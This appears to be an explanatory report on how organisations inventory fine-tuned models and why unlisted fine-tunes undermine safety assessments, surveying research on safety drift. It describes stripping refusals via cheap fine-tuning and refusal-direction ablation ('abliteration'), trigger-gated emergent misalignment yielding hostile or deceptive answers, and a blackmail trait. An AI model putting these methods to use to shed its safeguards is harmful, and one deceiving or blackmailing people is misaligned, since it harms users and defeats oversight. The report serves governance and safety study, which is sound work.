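# Inventories of fine-tuned models: how organisations track them, and what unlisted ones do to a safety assessment

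## What a fine-tuned model is and what an inventory of them does

A fine-tuned model, or fine-tune, is an AI model made by training an existing model further on new data. For example, a law firm might train one to review contracts the way its partners do, and an insurer might train one to apply its underwriting rules. An inventory is an organisation-wide list of the models in use, with each model's owner, origin, purpose, test results and status. Keeping one is mostly routine administration, but it matters for safety because a fine-tune can behave differently from the model it came from, and because making one now takes so little money and disk space that an organisation can easily have more of them than it knows about.

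### Base models and full fine-tuning

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on requests paired with good answers (instruction training). They also use examples or ratings that teach it to decline harmful requests (refusal training). Most models that companies adapt have already had both kinds of training.

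A fine-tune's base model is the model it starts from, whether that is a raw pretrained model or one that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Many engineers use the term only for raw models, but it is used more broadly here because an inventory has to record the starting point regardless of earlier training. A deployed model's lineage is the chain of parent models back to its base model, with the data and method used at each step.

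Fine-tuning alters the same weights that produce a model's refusals, so it can cause safety drift, which is a change in measured safety behaviour in either direction.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a complete new model as large as the original. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how a team at the publisher Thomson Reuters updated all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) from the Chinese company Alibaba. At two bytes for each of its 397 billion weights, a copy takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, which few organisations would overlook.

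### Adapters, and how small they are

An adapter is a small file of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour when loaded with it. The base model's own file stays as it was. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in matrices, and a matrix W turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every one of the d_in × d_out entries. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

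W′ = W + BA

Here B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The person training the adapter picks the rank r, which is a small number. The adapter then holds only r × (d_in + d_out) numbers for that matrix. B normally starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, a rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices takes up about 14 megabytes. The base model takes up 16 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much. The query and value matrices are part of the attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the pieces before it. The query matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096, so its adapter needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights. The value matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, so its adapter needs 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920. Together they need 212,992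 weights per layer, or 6,815,744 over the model's 32 layers, and each weight takes two bytes.

Some adapters are much larger. The *Tenet Research Preview* from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, describes a rank-64 LoRA across the whole of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It covers around 500,000 matrices, compared with 64 in the Llama example. But the 14-megabyte kind is the one that gets lost, because it fits in an email attachment or a code repository, needs no server of its own, and is missed by storage scans for multi-gigabyte model files. Checking the base model's weight hash won't reveal it either. A weight hash is a short code computed from a model file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The adapter is loaded beside the base model's file, so it can alter every answer while the hash still matches.

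One server can hold many adapters. It keeps a single copy of the base model in memory, and each request specifies which adapter to use. The server computes the base model's result and adds the correction from that adapter's A and B. A hundred adapters of the size above take up 1.4 gigabytes, less than a tenth of what the base model needs. A list of servers would show only one machine running Llama, so an inventory should list each of the hundred fine-tunes separately.

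The adapter also has to be used with the right base model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the link between adapter and base model among the dependencies that AI systems do not declare and no package-management tool enforces. An adapter trained on one release of a model may load without error on the next release if the matrices have the same shapes, even though nobody will have tested that combination.

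### Other ways to get a new model

Training is only one way to derive a model from another. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) sort the methods into seven types in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. Besides the two already described, the types that matter most for an inventory are merging, quantization and distillation.

Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. It needs no training data, and the resulting model has two or more parents. Engineers also use "merging" to mean building an adapter into its base model. They add BA to W once and save the result, so the 14-megabyte adapter becomes part of an ordinary-looking 16-gigabyte model. Quantization stores the same weights in fewer bits, for example four each instead of sixteen. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and changes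 its hash. Behaviour usually changes little, but the size of the change has to be measured. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's behaviour. The smaller model may contain none of the larger one's weights, which leaves less evidence for a provenance test, a test of whether one model derives from another based on their weights or outputs.

### Who holds the weights

An organisation can effectively own a fine-tuned model without having the file that contains its weights. Some AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets back a name to use when sending requests. The customer cannot hash the weights or find them on a disk, so it has to base the inventory entry on its training data, account records and bills. The provider can also change the model behind a name. Cesarano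 and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model that customers also accessed by name, fell from 84% to 51% accuracy at identifying prime numbers within three months.

An organisation can hash, test and copy a fine-tuned model whenever it likes if the model is stored on its own machines, and so can any employee with access to the disk.

Many arrangements fall between the two, with open weights running on somebody else's computers. Harvey trained Tenet with Fireworks, which runs such a platform. After each training step, the platform loaded the new weights into the running servers without restarting them. This happened during training, not in a finished product, but it shows that a server's running without interruption is no evidence that its model has stayed the same.

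### Who makes fine-tunes now

Several large firms announced fine-tunes in 2026. Thomson Reuters (2026) launched Thomson in August and put its investment at $40 million. Most of that went into research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run of the larger model cost under $450,000 in computing, about one percent of the total. The smaller figure matters more to anyone keeping an inventory because it is closer to the price of the next version.

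Harvey's post covers four fine-tunes. One is Tenet, and the other three are specialised models, each made with a different partner. Harvey intends its main model to call on these three as tools, so a lawyer using the finished product would see a single assistant. Harvey also wants law firms to be able to build their own models, which could eventually mean at least one fine-tune per client.

The insurer Travelers introduced TravelersLLM in June. Travelers says that the model was trained on more than 3 million insurance documents and that every employee can use it through an internal system, TravAI. Travelers (2026) calls the model proprietary and does not name a base model, but the analyst firm Forrester lists it among models built on open weights.

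| Fine-tune | Base model | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson-1.0-Large | Qwen3.5-397B | All weights | Thomson Reuters is putting Thomson into its CoCounsel Legal product, without saying which size |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | Qwen3.6-35B | All weights | Public download for academic and non-commercial use |
| Harvey Tenet | Kimi K3 | Reinforcement learning with a LoRA adapter | Research preview |
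| Harvey, company acquisitions | GLM-5.2 | Training on the model's own best runs | Research |
| Harvey, document tables | GLM-5.2 | Reinforcement learning | Research |
| Harvey, firm knowledge | Qwen3.8-27B | Distillation and reinforcement learning | Research |
| TravelersLLM | Travelers names none | Over 3 million documents | All employees |

Even this short table, compiled from what three companies chose to publicise, is incomplete in the column that matters most for lineage. Thomson's row is complete only because of the technical report. The launch announcement refers to "a strong open-source foundation" without naming Qwen.

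Forrester still calls the pace of such releases a "relative trickle" across most enterprises. That may well be right for named, publicly announced flagship models, but it is weak evidence about adapters that a single team trains for its own use, because nobody announces those.

### How many there are in public

The best view of the total comes from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Its *Models* page showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, up from the total of just over 2 million that Hugging Face (2026) gave for 2025. Most see little use, however. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected the records of 2.94 million models, of which only 97,940, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads.

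Counts of derivatives are less reliable. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, and 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), which fits the daily rate. Yet in August Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. The two companies presumably count different things, or count in different places, and the twofold difference reflects how loosely people use the word "derivative".

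Many derivatives are quantized copies rather than fine-tunes. Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models on the site and found that uploaders had left more than half of the fields for licence and derivation method empty. When they trained a classifier to fill the gaps, fine-tuning was the most common pattern, at about 57%. Because the classifier relied on configuration files and tags, its predictions are better evidence for the ranking than for the exact share.

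Some of these models are made to refuse less. In late October, four of the 30 entries on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" means that someone has edited out the model's refusals. One of the four, a Qwen3.8-27B derivative, was listed with 1.73 million downloads. An employee looking for a convenient version of Qwen can download a model like this as easily as the original.

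### What an inventory adds to the lists an organisation already has

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. By then developers had built many other generators on Stable Diffusion, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list them all. An inventory lets an organisation look up which of its own deployed models descend from a base model or dataset that turns out to be bad, who owns those models and who has tested them.

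A model registry, the software that stores model files and their versions, does part of this job. A good one supplies the inventory with names, dates and hashes, but it covers only what somebody put into it. A fine-tune on a provider's service has no file to store, and an adapter on a researcher's laptop may never be added. The registry can also hold hundreds of abandoned experiments that nobody uses.

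Many organisations also keep a list of AI use cases, such as "contract review" or "claims handling", but use cases do not correspond one-to-one with models. CoCounsel Legal uses Thomson for some work and other companies' models for the rest, so one product needs several inventory entries. TravelersLLM is a single model used for underwriting analysis, research and a range of automated assistants. An organisation could have a perfect list of use cases and still not know that somebody had replaced the model behind one of them.

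An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of the models, data and software that make up one AI system. It is narrower than an inventory, which can link to a bill of materials for each entry.

An unlisted fine-tune is one that is in use but not in the inventory. Some are oversights, such as when a team gets approval but never fills in the form, or retrains a listed model and keeps the old entry. Others come from shadow fine-tuning, the making or deploying of fine-tunes outside the organisation's approval process. A deployment check automatically blocks any model whose weight hash is not in the inventory. It can stop both kinds of unlisted fine-tune, but only on servers where it runs.

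Shadow fine-tuning differs from the more familiar problem of staff using chatbots without permission. An employee who pastes a client's letter into an unapproved chatbot sends data to a product that another company built, maintains and has presumably tested. If the employee instead trains an adapter on ten thousand client letters, the result is a new model whose developer is the organisation itself, and client data may be recoverable from its weights. The training can run on the organisation's own machines without sending any data out, so a filter on outside traffic will not catch it. A survey asking staff which chatbots they use will also miss it.

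## How fine-tuning changes a model's safety behaviour

Since 2023 researchers have found that fine-tuning often changes a model's safety behaviour. Most of the changes they have measured are for the worse, though some are for the better, and their size varies so much that one fine-tuned model's result is a poor guide to another's. The easiest way to fill in the safety test results in an inventory entry is to copy what the base model's developer published, but those results may not hold for the fine-tuned model.

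Most of the experiments work the same way. Researchers send a fixed set of prompts, called a benchmark, to both the base model and the fine-tune. A judge, usually another language model, then labels each answer. If the prompts ask for something harmful, the usual score is the refusal rate, the share of prompts the model declines to help with. Other benchmarks consist of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

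### The first experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, on three kinds of data. The first paired harmful requests with helpful answers. The second contained no harmful requests but taught the model to adopt a new, obedient identity. The third was Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. According to Stanford HAI's policy briefing *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost under $0.20 and was enough to undo the model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets also made the model comply with more harmful requests, though to a lesser extent.

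The second finding matters more for an inventory, since few employees set out to build a dangerous model. It also meant that customers could remove a provider's guardrails by accident, which undercut an argument then current in the debate over the EU's AI Act, that a general-purpose model with guardrails should not count as high-risk.

Qi and colleagues found that the damaged models gave fluent, detailed answers to harmful requests, and that their ordinary abilities had not always suffered, so a team that tested only for usefulness could have missed the change. The main weakness of the harmless-data experiment was that it used Alpaca as a stand-in for real business data. Companies normally fine-tune for a specific task, so it remained unclear whether a contract-review or triage model would behave the same way.

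### A hundred models in medicine and law

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of such models. It covers 100 models, some of them medical and legal fine-tunes already in wide use and others adapted from open base models under controlled conditions. The combination is useful because the deployed models show what organisations actually run and the controlled ones isolate the effect of training. The deployed models' makers chose different data, methods and settings, which makes causes hard to separate, and the controlled models may not resemble any in use.

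In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan and colleagues ran both general-purpose safety benchmarks and ones specific to each field. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes, and models frequently improved on one benchmark while getting worse on another. The results are therefore stronger evidence that safety becomes unstable than that it declines. Khan and colleagues recommend retesting each fine-tuned model in conditions close to its real use. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy organisation, published a brief on the same problem called *Out of Tune*, and engineering blogs such as tianpan.co's *The Fine-Tune That Erased the Alignment You Inherited* (2026) have also warned developers about it.

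The same fine-tuned model can score very differently on two safety benchmarks. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data and tested it on HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. The model refused 79.5% of the HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of the AdvBench ones. Part of that gap may have existed before the fine-tuning. Even so, an assessor would probably have approved the model after running only HarmBench but rejected it after running only AdvBench.

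### How far refusals fall

Seth and colleagues built their software library, SafeTune, mainly to compare ways of repairing drift, so they first had to produce some. They trained LoRA adapters for four instruction-tuned models on data from mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, making one pass through the data each time. They tested every model on the same seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in average refusal rate, in percentage points.

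| Base model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused harmful requests less often than their base models, and the other refused at the same rate. The most striking results came from fine-tuning for programming, which cut the smaller Llama model's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but hardly changed Qwen's.

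The results in the table come from single runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser et al., 2025) found surprisingly large variation after trivial changes to the training set-up. Such variation could explain a three-point difference in the table, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 64 points.

Real company data can do as much damage. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of customer support messages from a booking company. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse, the average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% before fine-tuning to single digits afterwards. The models were not especially cautious to begin with, but nothing about hotel or travel bookings would lead anyone to expect this further drop.

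Choudhari and Singh also compared training data that kept customers' personal details with data that removed them. Refusals fell most in the models trained on personal details, and more than a tenth of those models' answers were harmful and also leaked such details. The same models sometimes gave out customers' identifiers when asked philosophical questions. Swapping the speakers' roles in the training messages reduced the leaks but did not reliably restore refusals. Choudhari and Singh conclude that removing personal data is a safety measure as well as a legal duty. It is evidently only a partial measure, because refusals also fell after training on the cleaned data.

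### Medical models point both ways

Studies of medical fine-tuning show how much the results depend on which models and tests a researcher picks. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medical fine-tune of the same size and design. The fine-tune did worse on all six safety measures, including handling contradictory information, staying reliable when a prompt is emotional, and treating demographic groups alike. These measures are closer to a doctor's concerns than refusal rates are, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

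*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts as controllers for a care robot. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.451, which means that if medical training had no average effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost half the time. With 14 pairs, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, so the result does not establish that medical fine-tuning is safe on average.

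The differences among the 14 models are more informative than the average. The UltraMedical models improved consistently, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe got worse, and the result for Google's MedGemma depended on the model's size. The study attributes the declines to training on clinical questions, which rewards a model for following instructions and can make it less likely to refuse. UltraMedical's improvement suggests that developers can avoid this, but apparently they have to design for it.

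### Changes that an ordinary refusal test misses

Most safety benchmarks are in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers three model families and nine languages, and reports that safety results after fine-tuning depended on both the language of the training data and the language of the test. In some combinations, the models complied with four times as many adversarial requests as before fine-tuning. It also reports that training in other languages often changed a model's internal workings less than training in English did, but could still make it comply too readily or refuse too much. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on Polish claims, a good result on an English safety test is weak evidence of how the model will behave with Polish customers.

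Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at handling private information, which has little to do with refusing. Goel, Emde and colleagues, in *Privacy Collapse*, studied contextual privacy, the judgement that information given in one setting may be wrong to pass on in another. For example, a patient's diagnosis can go to a specialist but not to an employer. They fine-tuned six models, both open and closed, on harmless data, and found that the models shared information inappropriately with software tools and carried it over from one context to another. Training for helpfulness, on emotional conversations, or even on code that printed a program's internal variables for debugging could cause this. The models kept their high scores on standard safety and usefulness benchmarks.

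Following the advice to retest may therefore not be enough. An organisation could repeat every test that the base model's developer ran, get the same scores, and still deploy an assistant that no longer distinguishes private information from information it can share.

### Fine-tunes on public sites

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the training data, but an organisation that downloads somebody else's fine-tune usually does not. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited such fine-tunes from Hugging Face. They ran 15 benchmarks on derivatives of two small base models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows two of their four scores as percentage-point changes from the base model, where negative numbers are worse.

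| Model | Resisting misuse | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| *From Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct* | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B (raw pretrained model) | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| *From Qwen3-1.7B* | | |
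| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 |

On resisting misuse, the Llama group averaged 4.9 points worse than its base model and the Qwen group 0.7 points better. Neither average describes ordinary fine-tuning, because both groups include models that people deliberately made unsafe by removing refusals or training on harmful data. The first Llama entry is also the raw model from which Meta made the instruction-following version. It never had instruction or refusal training, so fine-tuning did not cause its low score.

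Excluding the raw model and the abliterated one, the other six Llama models average 3.3 points worse. Most of that comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO, and the other five average about one point worse.

The abliterated model lost only 1.9 points, which is odd because removing its refusals should have lowered its score far more. The edit may have barely worked, or a 1-billion-parameter model may refuse so inconsistently that there was little to remove. In either case, small differences in this audit deserve little weight. Han and Takahashi also picked models with good documentation, so their sample is a poor guide to the undocumented files that an organisation is most likely to lose track of.

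### Improvements that are not improvements

Qwen3-1.7B-FC has the best misuse score in the table, 18.5 points above its base model, and the worst score for harmless requests, 29.7 points below its base model. It probably refuses far more requests of both kinds. Staff who had to use it would probably look for another model, but a report that gave only the misuse score would make it look like the safest model in the audit.

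Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their refusal average has the same limitation. It does not show whether a model recognises harmful requests or has become generally unhelpful. They therefore report refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming separately.

A fine-tuned model sometimes gives incoherent answers to safety prompts, especially if the prompts look nothing like its training data, and these answers can distort the test results. The model will seem safer if the judge checks for harmful content, because nonsense contains none, and more dangerous if the judge checks for refusals, because nonsense doesn't contain those either. Neither check detects that the model is broken. Reading a few dozen answers usually will, and it takes little effort compared with the testing itself.

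Some safety improvements from fine-tuning look real. Vikhr-Instruct resisted misuse better than its base model and answered almost as many harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* treats UltraMedical's gains as evidence that medical training can preserve safety, because they were consistent.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

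One explanation starts with how a model refuses. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. Researchers record this list for many harmful prompts and many harmless ones, average each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. The result is a direction, r. In many chat models, the amount of r in h largely determines whether the model refuses. Subtracting that part gives

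h′ = h − (r·h)r

and a model running on h′ will often comply with requests that it would otherwise decline. Seth and colleagues include a small demonstration in SafeTune. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters refused four out of four harmful prompts, and none of the four after they removed r, although they had not changed a single weight. A similar edit written permanently into the weights is the usual way to make an abliterated model.

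If refusing depends on something this narrow, ordinary training could accidentally damage it. Several researchers argue that the weights behind safety behaviour also occupy only a few of a very large number of directions (a "low-rank subspace"). Training on insurance claims changes the weights in whatever way improves the model's predictions of insurance claims. The data contains no harmful requests or refusals, so nothing in it penalises changes to those few directions.

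Han and Takahashi's audit allows a partial check of the theory. They compared each fine-tune's refusal direction, r, with the base model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for the Llama derivatives and from 0.71 to 0.98 for the Qwen derivatives. It was only weakly linked to overall degradation, but that alone does not count much against the theory, because overall degradation includes loss of general knowledge, which r has no obvious reason to track. Sushi-Coder is harder for the theory to explain, because its refusal direction stayed close to the base model's and it still lost 13.5 points on resisting misuse.

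Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim about weights more directly in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They looked for separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models and concluded that there are none. They argue that the same weights produce safe behaviour and support the model's general learning. If so, a developer cannot protect safety by shielding part of the model from changes during training, because that would also stop the model from learning the new task.

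The two findings may be compatible, because one concerns the model's activity while it runs and the other concerns the weights that produce that activity. Refusals could pass through a single direction at run time even if the weights feeding it also had many other functions. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Feature Drift*. They split models' activity into separate features and found that some features already present in pretrained models had shifted in the chat versions to respond to harmful instructions. Altering those features changed whether the model refused. Refusal training had apparently repurposed existing features, and later training could repurpose them again.

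A geometric argument shows how damage can occur even when the new task seems to have nothing to do with safety. Let δ be the total change in the weights since fine-tuning began. Suppose that safety suffers only if δ moves along one sensitive direction, u, and that the harm is ½m(u·δ)², where m is large if the model is very sensitive. Training follows the slope of the task's error downhill. After a short time t,

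δ ≈ −t g + ½t² Hg

where g is the slope at the start and H, the curvature, describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Now suppose that the task initially pulls in a direction unrelated to safety, so that u·g = 0. The first term then does no harm. The second usually does some, because the curvature bends the path and Hg will generally have a part that lies along u. Putting the second term into the formula for harm gives

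harm ≈ ⅛m(u·Hg)² t⁴

Harm grows approximately with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the harm by 16. A trial a tenth as long would show only one ten-thousandth of the harm, so a short test could mislead a team into thinking the full run is safe. The approximation holds only near the start of training. It also assumes that the base model starts at the safest point available, so it can explain deterioration but not the improvements that some studies found.

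*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) links weaker guardrails after fine-tuning to greater similarity between the new training examples and those that originally taught the model safe behaviour. This fits the SafeTune results for general instructions, where every model lost between 26 and 44 points, since a varied set of requests and answers looks much like the data used to teach a model to be helpful and harmless.

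The form of the data may matter as well as its subject. *Objective Matters* (2026) describes a method by He and colleagues (2024) for finding the harmless examples that make a model easier to misuse. Fraser and colleagues report that many of the worst examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems. SafeTune, however, found mathematics to be the least damaging of its five subjects. Picking out the most damaging examples differs from training on a whole dataset, which may explain some of the conflict, but developers still have no simple rule about whether mathematics is safe to train on.

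### Emergent misalignment

In the cases above, the training data was harmless and the model mainly lost some of its caution. In emergent misalignment, the data is bad in one narrow respect, and the model then behaves badly on subjects the data didn't cover. In the experiment that gave the effect its name, researchers trained models on programming tasks whose example answers contained security flaws. The models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect appeared in both safety-trained models and raw pretrained ones. Raw models have no refusal training to lose, so an eroded refusal direction cannot fully explain the effect.

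Emergent misalignment does not require a large model or a large team. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced it in smaller open models during the final project week of a training programme for safety researchers. They also produced it by fine-tuning on dangerous medical advice instead of flawed code. They then made the misalignment appear only in response to a trigger, which took less data. Testing such a model without the trigger would not reveal the misalignment.

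The size of the adapter also matters. *Narrow fine-tuning erodes safety alignment in vision-language agents* (2026) reports that when researchers trained Gemma3-4B, a model that handles images and text, on narrow sets of harmful examples, misalignment rose steadily with LoRA rank, which determines the adapter's size. At rank 128, the misalignment score was about 71 in tests that included images and substantially lower in tests with text alone, so a text-only safety check would have understated the problem.

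All of this work used deliberately bad data. Few organisations would knowingly train on dangerous medical advice, but many have old code with security holes, or guidance that was correct when it was written and has since become harmful. These experiments do not settle how much of that material it takes to cause emergent misalignment in an otherwise ordinary dataset.

Removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data may not be enough to prevent unwanted traits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind team's attempts to trace such traits back to the data that caused them. Another model, the teacher, had written the answers used for training. Two of the traits were confusion about the current date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers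 removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

This matters for any model fine-tuned by distillation, such as the firm-knowledge model that Harvey trained. A reviewer could read all the training data, find nothing objectionable, and still not know what the student model had learned from its teacher.

### Whether anything predicts the drift

Han and Takahashi compared the stated purpose and safety notes in their models' published descriptions with the measured results. They found that neither could replace testing as a way to identify which fine-tunes to worry about. Changes in safety behaviour ranged from almost none to sharp swings, whether or not a model had safety notes.

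Ordinary performance scores are also not much help in detecting changes in safety. In the multilingual study, these changes were unrelated to changes in general capability, so a fine-tuned model may do its job well whether its safety behaviour has changed a lot or not at all.

The subject of the training data is a more promising predictor of the change in safety, at least within one laboratory. SafeTune's 16 fine-tunes fell by about 23 points on average. Predicting that figure for every model gives errors of more than ten points in nine cases, while predicting the average for each subject gives only two such errors. This overstates the method's accuracy, because the averages come from the same results they are supposed to predict, and the medical and legal averages rest on two models each. Seth and colleagues also trained every model with the same recipe, which separate teams in a real organisation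 would not do. An organisation's inventory is probably closer to the medical models from different developers, only half of which were safer than their counterparts.

Both of the remaining errors are in programming, one of the most common reasons to fine-tune a model. Refusal rates there fell by 29 points on average. Relying on that average would have raised a false alarm for Qwen3-4B, whose refusal rate barely moved, and understated the loss for Llama-3.2-3B by 35 points.

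## What an unlisted fine-tune does to a safety assessment

A safety assessment ends in a claim, for example that the AI models a company runs are safe enough for the work it gives them. Engineers in safety-critical industries often set out the reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that links the claim to evidence. Unlisted fine-tunes are a problem for such a case because the claim usually covers every model the organisation runs, while the evidence covers only the models somebody wrote down. The argument has four steps:

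1. The organisation claims that all the models it runs are acceptably safe.
2. A fine-tune's safety behaviour can differ from that of its base model and of other fine-tunes.
3. The organisation has tested only the models on its list.
4. Its tests therefore give no support to the claim as far as unlisted models are concerned.

Organisations do make claims this broad. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* that assesses the overall risk from its activities, including models it runs only internally. The evidence for the second step is the drift measurements, mainly those of the 100 models in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*. The third step has exceptions, because a team may test a model without listing it, but an assessor is unlikely to find those results.

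*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the general principle behind the fourth step, which is that assurance depends partly on complete evidence, meaning that somebody has analysed all the hazards. If a model is unlisted, nobody has analysed its hazards, so the evidence is incomplete.

A ban on unlisted fine-tunes is poor evidence that there are none. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. It also cites a modelling study in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline policy. According to research reviewed in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), strict rules may even push staff towards informal use. These sources concern AI tools in general, and fine-tuning takes more effort than opening a chatbot, so the rates for unlisted fine-tuning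 may be lower.

### Unknown, untraced and untested models

An organisation may not know that a model exists, may know of it but not where it came from, or may know its origin but never have tested it. The table shows how each gap affects five parts of an assessment. Hazard identification means working out how a system could do harm, incident tracing means finding the cause after something goes wrong, and recall means withdrawing every model that shares a fault.

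| Part of the assessment | Existence unknown | Origin unknown | Origin known, but untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Fails | Misses hazards inherited from the base model or training data | Can start from the base model's known hazards |
| Testing | Fails | Possible, but with no base model for comparison | Missing, but can start at once |
| Monitoring | Fails unless the model's traffic happens to pass a monitored point | Works | Works, but with no test results to show what to watch for |
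| Incident tracing | May never reach the model | Reaches the model but perhaps not the cause | Works |
| Recall | Fails | Can withdraw the model, but may miss it when its base model is recalled | Works |

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compared the models active in a company's cloud account with the company's registry and found an unlisted fine-tuned classifier in production. The classifier had no documented training data, risk classification or owner. The company's name, Acme Financial Services, suggests a demonstration, and the paper promotes the software it evaluates, so the case is an illustration rather than a measurement. In a real firm, if such a classifier sorted loan applications and began rejecting the wrong people, the complaints would reach a department that didn't know a model was involved.

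A company can respond quickly to a problem only once it knows about it. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic already knew these models existed, but a company with an unlisted fine-tune would be unaware of both the model and any misuse of it.

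Many models of unknown origin are public downloads, but they can also come from vendors. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that a company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a model often gets only access to the finished model and has to trust what the vendor says it was built on. They also cite evidence that attack prompts developed against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts developed against unrelated models. An organisation that does not know a model's base may therefore not realise that a newly published attack threatens that model.

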